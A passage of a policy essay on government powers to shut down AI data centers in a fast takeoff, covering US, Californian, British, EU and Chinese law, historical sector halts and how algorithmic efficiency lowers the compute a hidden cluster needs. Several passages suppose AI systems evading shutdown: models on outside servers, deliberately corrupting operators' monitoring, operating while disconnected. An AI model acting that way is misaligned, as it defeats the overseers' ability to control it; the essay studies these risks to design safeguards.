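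In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. OpenAI took nine days to trace the July attack to its own agents, which supports his view. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. That could happen, but OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed on September 20 without any federal minimum in place. A duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism would help even if the secretary never issued an order, especially if inspectors tested the mechanism.

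Thierer's worry about abuse is harder to answer. A president who could switch off a widely used information service might do so for political reasons, and Thierer thinks this raises First Amendment problems. In 2010 Congress considered emergency powers over the internet and abandoned them, partly for fear that they would threaten speech. Supporters had argued that the proposal was narrower than section 706, which was already law. The Kill Switch Act could likewise be safer than current law if officials used its defined procedure instead of stretching old laws. But it doesn't repeal any of those laws, so a president would have the new power as well as the old ones.

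Thierer adds that American rules don't bind Chinese developers and could put American companies at a disadvantage. Keeping an off-switch is probably only a small disadvantage, but an order that stopped one American company for months would be a much larger one.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also backs a kill switch requirement, though he and Lieu both oppose slowing AI development in general. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by January 3, 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

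Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They will still be short of the 60 votes needed to end a Senate filibuster and well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest in kill switches but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

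### California's recommendations

California may be the first to legislate a shutdown power. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released an 85-page plan that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system itself. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that an order would stay in force during a court challenge. Developers would have to work with their cloud providers to prepare shutdown procedures for both training and public services, and independent experts would test those procedures periodically.

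The plan fits a fast takeoff better than the federal bill does. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research, and report serious incidents within 48 hours and imminent catastrophic risks within 24. The federal bill and California's existing law both allow 15 days. If AI were advancing at ten times today's pace, a report filed on day 15 would arrive after as much progress as now takes 150 days.

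California can put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic because both have their headquarters there. It has less control over their machines, since many are in other states, where California police can't cut the power. According to Al Bayan, the plan acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Companies could also argue that only Congress may regulate a national industry in this way, and the Trump administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

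The plan had no legal force when it came out. Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly after taking office in January. Newsom had earlier vetoed a 2024 bill that included one part of the plan, a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. A 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly noted that the bill's successor, which Newsom signed, left the requirement out.

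### The British amendment

In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, backed by the campaign group ControlAI, proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the amendment would let a minister shut down AI systems or whole data centers that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. A minister could then act without the developer's cooperation, and the exercises would test the equipment in advance.

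The minister would have to give the operator as much notice as possible, so that it could go to the High Court, but during a takeoff there might be no time for notice. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government did not, and such amendments rarely become law without its support. Britain also has little of the world's AI compute, most of which is in the United States.

British ministers can make emergency regulations within hours under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting energy, money or communications. The regulations can ban activities and allow property to be taken. No government has used this power, and it might not cover a takeoff that did not yet visibly threaten anyone.

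### The European Union and China

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the developers of general-purpose AI models and evaluate the models. It can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk to the Union, or to restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how quickly the Commission can use them. The rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, but the Commission can skip this in urgent cases.

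A developer that withdrew a model from the European market could still run the model itself, as Anthropic could after its withdrawal in June. The act also largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. National governments remain responsible for national security, so an order to cut power to a data center in France or Ireland would probably come from that country's government.

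Chinese authorities appear to face fewer legal obstacles. The Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council approve temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area to protect national security or public order. Even before that law existed, officials cut off most of Xinjiang's internet within hours of riots in July 2009 and didn't fully restore it for ten months. State-owned companies run the power grid and the main telecom networks, so the government would rarely need to persuade a private utility. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend public services but, like the European act, don't cover research that isn't offered to the public. The government appears able to stop a leading Chinese developer, but how it would decide to do so is much less clear.

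### Combining speed with safeguards

Requiring a judge to approve a shutdown in advance can prevent abuse, but the hearing takes time. If AI were advancing at ten times today's pace, a delay of ten working days, or two weeks, would allow as much progress as 140 days do now. Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can start emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately but must apply to a court within seven days. Congress could adopt the same compromise for AI shutdowns.

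The Kill Switch Act provides for review only after an order has been issued. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request counts as refused if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but it has to obey in the meantime. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticizes Trump's executive order on AI for relying on broad discretion and trying to avoid the courts. The bill would at least guarantee that a company could go to court.

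An expiry date limits the harm from a mistaken order. If a shutdown costs *c* a day and lasts *d* days before someone has to renew it, the earlier rule for acting becomes

*p* > *cd*/*L*,

where *p* is the probability of real danger and *L* is the loss avoided. Officials could justify a seven-day order at about an eighth of the probability they would need for a 60-day one. This assumes that seven days is long enough to prevent the loss or to find better evidence.

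| Power | How long an order lasts | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | 90 days if it conflicts with environmental law, renewable | Payment for power supplied |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | 15 days, renewable | Recovery of some costs |
| Communications Act, section 706, wire facilities | Up to six months after the war or threat ends | Just compensation |
| Civil Contingencies Act (UK) | Seven days unless Parliament approves, and 30 days at most | Depends on the regulations |
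| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | No end date | None |

Expiry dates achieve little if renewal is automatic. The Department of Energy has kept a Michigan coal plant open long after its planned retirement in May 2025 with successive 90-day orders under section 202(c). The British rule is stricter because a separate institution, Parliament, has to agree.

Compensation could make companies more willing to obey a shutdown order, but the expense might make governments slower to issue one. The United States' share of the computing capacity projected for the end of 2026 is 38 million H100-equivalents, which would have a rental value of about $1.8 billion a day at $2 an hour each. The Constitution might not require the government to pay. In 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed gold mine owners nothing for a wartime order to close their mines. Congress could still promise to cover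 some losses, perhaps only for companies that comply promptly and customers who did not contribute to the danger.

A strict time limit also creates a danger, since the machines could restart if a legislature failed to vote. The British amendment would instead require a data center to reduce the risk and install incident monitoring before resuming, however long that took.

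## Past cases of governments halting a whole sector

No government has shut down a country's AI data centers, but governments have stopped other industries, sometimes on legal grounds as doubtful as those available against an AI developer. The United States closed its banks in 1933 and its airspace in 2001, Egypt disconnected its internet in 2011, and China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021. The first three halts took effect within hours of the order. Cryptocurrency mining is the most similar to AI, because it also runs on specialized chips in buildings that need a lot of electricity. The mining shutdown took weeks and was never complete.

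### American airspace, September 11, 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs air traffic over the United States. In 2001 its controllers worked at 22 regional centers, which coordinated with a national Command Center in Virginia. At about 8:25 a.m. on September 11, a controller at the Boston center realized that hijackers had taken over American Airlines Flight 11. They flew it into the World Trade Center at 8:46, and a second aircraft hit at 9:03.

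The regional centers acted first. New York closed its airspace at 9:05, and Boston stopped departures. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a manager at the Command Center then asked FAA headquarters whether to stop takeoffs nationwide. The Command Center gave the order at 9:25, while executives were still discussing it. At 9:42, after television reports that a plane had hit the Pentagon, Ben Sliney, on his first day as the Command Center's national operations manager, ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. The FAA already had legal control over the use of airspace, so he did not have to wait for a declaration of emergency.

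About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident. The trade magazine AIN (2007) gives the FAA's official time for the last landing as 2:16 p.m., but other accounts say 12:16 p.m., so the landings took between two and a half and four and a half hours. Conditions were favorable. Time's *The Day the FAA Stopped the World* notes that Tuesday was one of the two quietest travel days of the week and that the weather was clear in the crowded northeast.

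When the FAA grounded all civil aircraft on September 11, 2001, it already had a plan for doing so, written in 1971 for defense emergencies. AIN reports that the officials in charge probably didn't know the plan existed, but the steps they improvised closely matched it. Controllers evidently managed without the plan because they already gave pilots instructions all day. The FAA later had to retract its claim that this was the first such grounding, since it had grounded all civil aircraft for at least three defense exercises decades earlier.

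Military, police and medical flights continued. Many airliners arriving from overseas went to Canada, including 38 to the small town of Gander. Airlines began flying again on September 13 with new security checks, but private pilots waited longer. AIN reports that on September 16, private flights under air traffic control could travel to and from only a few foreign countries, and one Chicago airport was still closed.

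### The bank holiday of March 1933

Franklin Roosevelt became president on Saturday, March 4, 1933, during a nationwide run on the banks. At 1 a.m. on Monday he suspended all banking transactions in the country for four days, as Financial History (2023) recounts. The order covered roughly 18,000 banks, too many to telephone one by one. But governors had already closed or restricted the banks in almost every state, so Roosevelt mostly extended and unified a halt that had begun in Michigan three weeks earlier.

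Roosevelt's legal basis for closing the banks was weak, because he relied on a wartime law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, when the country was at peace. *Proclamation 2039* (Roosevelt, 1933) blamed hoarding and foreign speculation for creating a national emergency. His predecessor, Herbert Hoover, had considered using the same law, but his attorney general doubted that it applied, and Hoover would not act without Roosevelt's public support.

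Congress removed the doubt on March 9, the day it convened. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers* explains that legislators recognized that Roosevelt's authority was weak. They extended the law to any national emergency a president declared and retroactively approved his earlier actions. President Truman got no such approval when he seized the steel mills in 1952. A president who shut down data centers on doubtful legal grounds could also ask Congress to approve the order afterward, but Congress would probably act quickly only if the danger were as obvious as a bank run.

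The Treasury soon made exceptions to the halt, letting banks make change, open safe deposit boxes, and pay out money for food, medicine and wages. A government that wanted to keep hospital records online during an AI shutdown would need similar exceptions.

Banks reopened more gradually than they had closed. *Proclamation 2040* (Roosevelt, 1933) extended the holiday beyond its original four days. An order of March 10 authorized the Treasury secretary to let individual banks resume business (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, *Banking Holiday of 1933*, 1933). The first reopened on March 13. According to Financial History, officials were to examine the banks under the new law and let the sound ones resume. Around 12,000 were open within days, and about 2,000 never reopened. The Treasury kept its licensing power until 1947, when Truman's *Amending Proclamations March 6 and March 9, 1933, and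 Executive Order* declared it no longer necessary.

Under licensing, a bank stayed closed until officials approved it, so the halt could not lapse by accident, and each bank still had a clear way to reopen.

### Egypt's internet, January 2011

Mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak began in Egypt on January 25, 2011. Two days later his government ordered internet providers to disconnect the country. Internet networks announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. An engineer can withdraw a provider's announcements with a few commands, which makes the provider unreachable from outside.

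*Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) reconstructs the shutdown from public routing records. At 20:00 GMT on January 27, 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses were visible to the rest of the world. Starting at 22:12, about 2,500 of them vanished within 20 minutes. By 23:30, only 176 (6 percent) were left. LWN's *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (2011) quotes a higher count from the monitoring company Renesys, of about 3,500 routes withdrawn almost simultaneously.

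The government could move this fast because it needed only a few companies to comply. Infowarrior's *Egypt Leaves the Internet too*, a repost of Renesys's findings, names four large providers that most Egyptian users and businesses depended on. The state also controlled the company that ran the main international exchange. Vodafone, one of the four providers, said that Egyptian law allowed the authorities to give such an order and required the company to comply.

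One smaller provider, Noor, stayed connected at first. *Egypt has left the internet* (Schneider, 2011) noted that Noor served the Egyptian stock exchange, which may be why the government spared it. Dainotti and colleagues found that a provider with 83 address blocks and the same kind of customers stayed up until 20:46 GMT on January 31, when all 83 disappeared almost at once. *Connectivity status for Egypt* (Eubanks, 2011) reported that evening that Noor was offline and that the stock exchange appeared to be offline too. Fiber cables that carried traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt appeared to be working normally.

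Egypt's computers could keep running during the internet shutdown. Dainotti and colleagues could still detect machines infected with the Conficker worm, because it kept sending out probes and some networks could transmit data even though they couldn't receive any. Other infected machines appear to have been waiting for instructions from a remote controller, and they joined a worldwide scan only after the country reconnected. An AI system that could work without outside instructions would be more like Conficker, and could keep operating while disconnected.

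Egypt's internet came back on February 2, when more than 2,500 address blocks returned within about half an hour. The shutdown had worked technically, but the protests grew anyway, and Mubarak resigned on February 11.

Libya cut itself off from the internet later that month. A single state-owned operator announced 12 of the country's 13 address blocks, and all 12 disappeared from the routing records within minutes. On the second night the blocks reappeared after about an hour, but Libyans stayed offline until morning, apparently because the operator had switched to filtering their traffic. The routing records alone would have wrongly suggested that the shutdown was over.

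### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining, 2021

Bitcoin miners earn money by running specialized chips that repeatedly guess at the answer to a mathematical puzzle. Analysts measure the total guessing speed of all miners, called the hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses. Large mines look much like data centers, and cutting their power is an easy way to stop them.

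The best figures on where bitcoin miners operate come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which collects location data from mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, reports that China's share of the world's hashrate, the computing power used for mining, had already fallen from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021. The sampled pools had about 37 percent of the world's hashrate.

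On May 21, 2021, the Chinese government's Financial Stability and Development Committee announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, citing financial risks. Provinces carried it out over the following weeks. Sichuan, for instance, told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines by June 20. Bitcoin's global hashrate fell to its low of 57 EH/s on June 27, more than five weeks after the announcement. The government banned mining entirely in September, according to Forkast's *China banned Bitcoin mining and became world’s No.2 Bitcoin miner* (2022).

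The center's later report, Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), makes it possible to follow the move abroad.

| Date | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

By December 21 Bitcoin's global hashrate had climbed back to 194 EH/s, almost its level before China's mining ban. Miners could move quickly partly because many already trucked their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan every year for the cheap hydropower of the rainy season, then back again.

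The zero for August is probably wrong. China's reported hashrate jumped from zero to 30 EH/s in September, which the Cambridge researchers considered too fast for miners to have restarted, since hidden sites on that scale take time to find or build. They think it more likely that many miners never stopped and used foreign proxy servers to hide their location. For two months, the best available data showed full compliance with the ban while perhaps a third of the industry was still running. The researchers say these miners avoided detection largely by using off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites.

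Covert Bitcoin mining has continued in China despite the 2021 ban. South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) puts China's share of global mining at 14 percent in October 2025, and Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026) puts it at 12 percent. Both use figures from Hashrate Index, a mining data service. In Bitcoin We Trust's *Bitcoin Miners Built an Empire. AI Wants the Power* (2026) cautions that the service partly infers where miners are located.

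The world's hashrate has grown about fivefold since 2021, so even a small share is now a lot of computation:

- before the ban: 46% of about 194 EH/s ≈ 89 EH/s
- in 2026: 12% of 953 EH/s ≈ 114 EH/s

If these estimates are roughly right, China's illegal miners now do more computation than its legal industry did before the ban, largely because mining chips have improved. The ban greatly reduced China's share of the industry, but a government trying to keep AI below a fixed level of capability would care about the total amount of computation, and by that measure the ban had failed within five years.

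### What made a fast halt possible

Five conditions seem to explain most of the difference in speed between the cases.

| Condition | US airspace | US banks | Egypt's internet | Chinese mining | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command channel already in use | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Few operators | No, but only 22 control centers | No | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Owners who cooperate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain |
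| A visible cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A short expected duration | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear |

The small number of operators would be the biggest help to a government trying to halt AI data centers. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a government could reach most of it by contacting a few companies. Any compute left running would be a bigger problem than the networks left online in Egypt's internet shutdown. The Egyptian government could tolerate the 6 percent of address blocks that stayed visible, but 6 percent of the AI chips running at the end of 2025 would be almost a million H100-equivalents, about ten times what Barnett thinks a developer needs to train a frontier model.

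No government office is in constant contact with every large AI data center, as the Command Center was with its regional centers. The June 2026 order against Anthropic only had to reach one company. Stopping the whole industry would mean reaching every owner, and at many sites both a landlord and a tenant. The experience of 2001 suggests setting up a channel that operators also use for routine business, such as reporting outages, because staff may forget about one reserved for emergencies. Grid operators come closest to having such a channel, but a site may respond to their instructions by just switching to its generators.

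A frequently used channel for ordering halts also makes needless halts easier. In February 2026 the FAA closed the airspace around El Paso without warning, reportedly because border officials had used an experimental anti-drone laser without coordinating with the agency. The FAA reopened the airspace within hours.

Cooperation may depend mostly on whether owners think a halt is good for them. Pilots wanted to land. Banks were losing deposits, and a national bank holiday spared each of them the stigma of closing first. Miners earned nothing from idle machines, so they moved or hid them. An AI developer would lose revenue and perhaps its lead, but it might welcome an order that stopped its competitors too. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are a hopeful sign, though both were voluntary and partial.

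When the US government grounded civilian flights in 2001 and closed the banks in 1933, the reason was obvious. The 2001 attacks were shown live on television, and in 1933 people were lining up outside banks. An AI takeoff inside a company's research cluster might look like ordinary work, with no victims to alert anyone.

Owners are also more patient when they expect a halt to be short. Roosevelt promised that the banks would close for four days, and they began reopening after seven. An expiry date on an AI shutdown order might make companies more patient too, but if they expected endless renewals, they would have the same reasons to leave or hide as the miners did.

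Even when these conditions held, officials needed time to decide. Sliney gave the landing order 39 minutes after the second crash. The Egyptian government acted after two days of protests, and the national bank holiday came three weeks after Michigan's. In Egypt and the banking crisis, deciding took far longer than carrying out the decision. Anyone who argues that a state could stop AI within days because it has stopped other industries within hours is leaving out most of the response time.

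### Limits of the comparison

People remember these halts because they were dramatic and, in three cases, quick. Cases where officials argued until it was too late, or never considered a halt, are much harder to find in the records. Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues have assembled data on many government-ordered internet shutdowns, which are a better basis for judging how such orders usually go. No similar collection seems to exist for whole industries. Halts that failed slowly are also easy to find. For example, Americans kept drinking while the United States banned the sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933.

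The fast halts also worked on people who obeyed. The September 11 hijackers were adversaries inside the system, and Sliney's order had no effect on them. Three of the four hijacked planes had crashed before he gave it, and the fourth crashed after its passengers fought back. The hijackers had switched off the transponders, which identify an aircraft to controllers, on three of the planes, and one of those flew toward Washington undetected for 36 minutes. Half an hour after Flight 11 crashed, the FAA told the military that it was still in the air, and fighters took off to intercept it. The FAA made that mistake by accident, but an AI system with access to its operators' monitoring could cause many more on purpose.

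A general halt can still help against an adversary who ignores it, because it removes the harmless activity that could hide them. Once thousands of aircraft had landed, controllers could have spotted a hijacked one more easily. If most AI data centers were off, a large cluster still drawing power might stand out in the same way. This would work poorly for small sites, as China's scattered miners have shown.

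AI development is also harder to halt for practical reasons. A state that prevents takeoffs will clear the sky within a day, whatever the pilots want, because aircraft must land when their fuel runs low, but a chip with a power supply can run for years. A bank that defied the holiday would have been noticed because it had to do business with the public, whereas an AI developer can continue its research without customers.

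Keeping a sector shut down is harder than shutting it down. By September 15, 2001, Continental Airlines had announced that it would cut its long-term schedule by 20 percent and lay off up to 12,000 people, and within two weeks of the September 11 attacks Congress had approved a $15 billion rescue for the airlines. Egypt's government abandoned its internet shutdown after five days. Only one of the four halts was meant to be permanent, and it was also the only one that people evaded.

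Halting air travel in 2001 and banking in 1933 for a few days was useful because officials knew how to use the time. Airports added security checks, and regulators used existing methods to sort sound banks from failing ones. A halt to AI data centers would make restarting them safer only if someone used it to find and fix what was wrong with the AI system, and nobody has a reliable procedure for that yet.

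## How algorithmic efficiency lowers the amount of compute that matters

Better chips have probably let China's illegal Bitcoin miners outgrow the industry that the government banned in 2021. AI developers who evaded a shutdown could make similar gains without buying any chips, because better algorithms would get more out of the ones they had. This is a problem for the fifth premise, that the compute left running after a shutdown is too small to continue a takeoff, because an amount that is too small today may be enough in a year or two.

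### How fast the requirement falls

A given capability takes a roughly fixed amount of effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), so developers need less physical compute for it as their algorithms improve. If the capability takes *C* operations now and efficiency grows *g*-fold a year, then after *t* years it takes

*C*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup>.

The same formula works for the number of chips, provided the type of chip and the length of the training run stay the same. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train, the upper end of Barnett's estimate for a frontier model. The time until *N* chips are enough is

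*t* = ln(100,000/*N*) / ln *g*.

| Yearly efficiency gain (*g*) | Until 1,000 chips are enough | Until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 8 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1,000 (hypothetical) | 8 months | 15 months |

The last column uses 16 chips because one proposed international AI agreement would regulate only clusters larger than 16 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares such proposals. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, that limit would stop working after about five years.

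The first three rates come from published estimates, and the fourth represents a takeoff. If efficiency normally grows sixfold a year, research going about four times as fast would produce a thousandfold gain in a year. The formula assumes that this research continues, but a shutdown that stopped most experiments would slow the research. The bottom row therefore describes a takeoff that continues at a site the state missed.

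Running a trained model is getting cheaper too. Tadepalli cites an estimate that, for openly available models, better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a fixed test score about threefold a year, not counting savings from cheaper hardware. At that rate, if one percent of OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 200,000 researchers, as estimated earlier, the same chips could run 600,000 of the same quality a year later.

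### What researchers have measured

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and co-authors, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. People usually round this to a threefold efficiency gain each year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. Later stages such as reinforcement learning have since become much more important.

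Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of performance. They put the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale, then related each model's capability to its training compute:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

The slope *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* rises as algorithms and data improve. To estimate *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

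e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6.

The uncertainty ranges from no improvement to a 50-fold gain each year, and most of it comes from *k*. The three Llama families implied yearly gains of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Barnett works, uses a simpler method. For each level of capability, it measures how quickly the least training compute any model had used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The post's overall estimate for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

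The full version on LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, checks this against two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. The newer model outperformed the older one after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of about 40-fold a year. A critic in the comments objected that results for individual capability levels ran from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold, which suggested the method was unreliable. He also thought newer models were more likely to have been tuned to do well on tests. But his own forecast for one capability level was a 13-fold fall in a year, and he agreed that threefold was too low for what MIRI was measuring.

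The lowest estimate of efficiency improvement, 1.57-fold a year, comes from an experiment. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* trained small models from scratch, using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the whole period, better data contributed a 12-fold gain and better model designs 3.7-fold. This approach avoids having to guess how much compute a company used. However, the largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, a ten-millionth of a run at the threshold in the revoked US executive order, and the researchers expect that many gains appear only in larger models.

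Ho reviews most of this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. He also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that his 2024 study assumed all developers had equally good software at any given time. Without that assumption, the growth rate might be up to nine times lower.

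If the amount of compute that matters falls tenfold a year, a shutdown that leaves a safe amount running in January may leave ten times too much by the following January. If it falls 1.57-fold a year, the same change would take about five years. A government can't tell from the evidence which rate it would face, so planning for the faster one would be safer.

### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI measured how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability. Advancing the frontier may be much harder to do with little compute. A follower knows that the capability is possible and can often copy published methods. It can also use distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

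The estimates differ partly because MIRI counted distilled models, while Ho and colleagues tried to leave them out. MIRI also tested models at their highest reasoning setting, so some of the apparent saving in training compute came from using more compute to run the model.

Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but Epoch AI notes that it doesn't let a developer surpass its best model with the same compute. The right rate of efficiency improvement for a government to assume therefore depends on when it acts. If a dangerous model already exists at the time of the shutdown, a hidden group only has to catch up with it, and MIRI's figures of 16 to 60 apply. If nobody has built such a model yet, the group has to advance the frontier with few chips, which is probably slower. Stopping the leading developers would also keep them from producing better models for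 others to copy.

A hidden group could save time by stealing a leading developer's methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that proprietary techniques make the compute needed for the same capability differ by up to 61-fold between developers. Improvements that all developers shared raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period the paper covers. If efficiency triples each year, a 61-fold advantage equals nearly four years of progress. A state that wants to keep the compute requirement high therefore has to protect algorithms from theft as well as control chips.

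### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho's 2024 study implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions responsible. They removed modern features from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the features they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other researchers estimated that the remaining inventions contributed less than another tenfold.

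Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes that help more as training runs get larger. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. In the experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a low standard of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that early transformers would have an advantage of about 350-fold at the size of 2023 training runs. Their estimate of the total gain from all the changes is 3,360-fold at that size, but the gain might be only 20-fold for a training run of 10<sup>16</sup> operations.

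These results suggest that a hidden cluster would benefit less from new algorithms than a frontier data center. Its operators might also have trouble finding them, because an algorithm that works very well at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory limits, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

The historical rate may also be a poor guide to how quickly the compute needed to match today's models will fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that as training runs grew, the efficiency advantage of transformers that use only part of their network at a time rose by about 63 percent a year over LSTMs, an older design, but stayed at twofold over ordinary transformers. Progress measured against LSTMs can therefore look rapid even if nobody has invented anything new. If compute stopped growing, much of that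 apparent progress might stop too.

But a hidden cluster may not be small in the relevant sense. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed for 100 days perform

1,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8.6 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations,

which is more than 250 times the 2023 scale in the study. A cluster of that size could already use every scale-dependent gain that Gundlach and colleagues describe. It would miss only gains that need still larger runs. Scale dependence gives much better protection against someone with a few gaming computers.

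The evidence for it is also limited. The experiments used less than 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so the figures for 2023 require extrapolating across at least four orders of magnitude. The study leaves out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023. Epoch AI adds that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. If data is the main cause, a hidden group could gain a lot by copying a good dataset.

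### Thresholds already in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup>. Both laws allow training above their thresholds but impose duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, which could help a government know where to look before an emergency.

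Better algorithms gradually let developers train dangerous models with less compute than these limits. A capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations now would take 10<sup>25</sup> after about two years if efficiency grew threefold a year, after 15 months if it grew sixfold a year and after seven months if it grew 60-fold a year. A developer with 1,000 H100s could already train a model for more than nine months without crossing the European threshold.

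At the same time, fixed thresholds cover a growing number of ordinary models, because developers keep spending more on training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the biggest runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10<sup>26</sup>. Regulators could supervise dozens of harmless models and still miss an efficient, dangerous one.

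Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it reason longer before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times more pretraining compute, though they cost much more to run. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model. It also lists other ways to build a frontier model below the threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of an existing one. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, according to Ansari.

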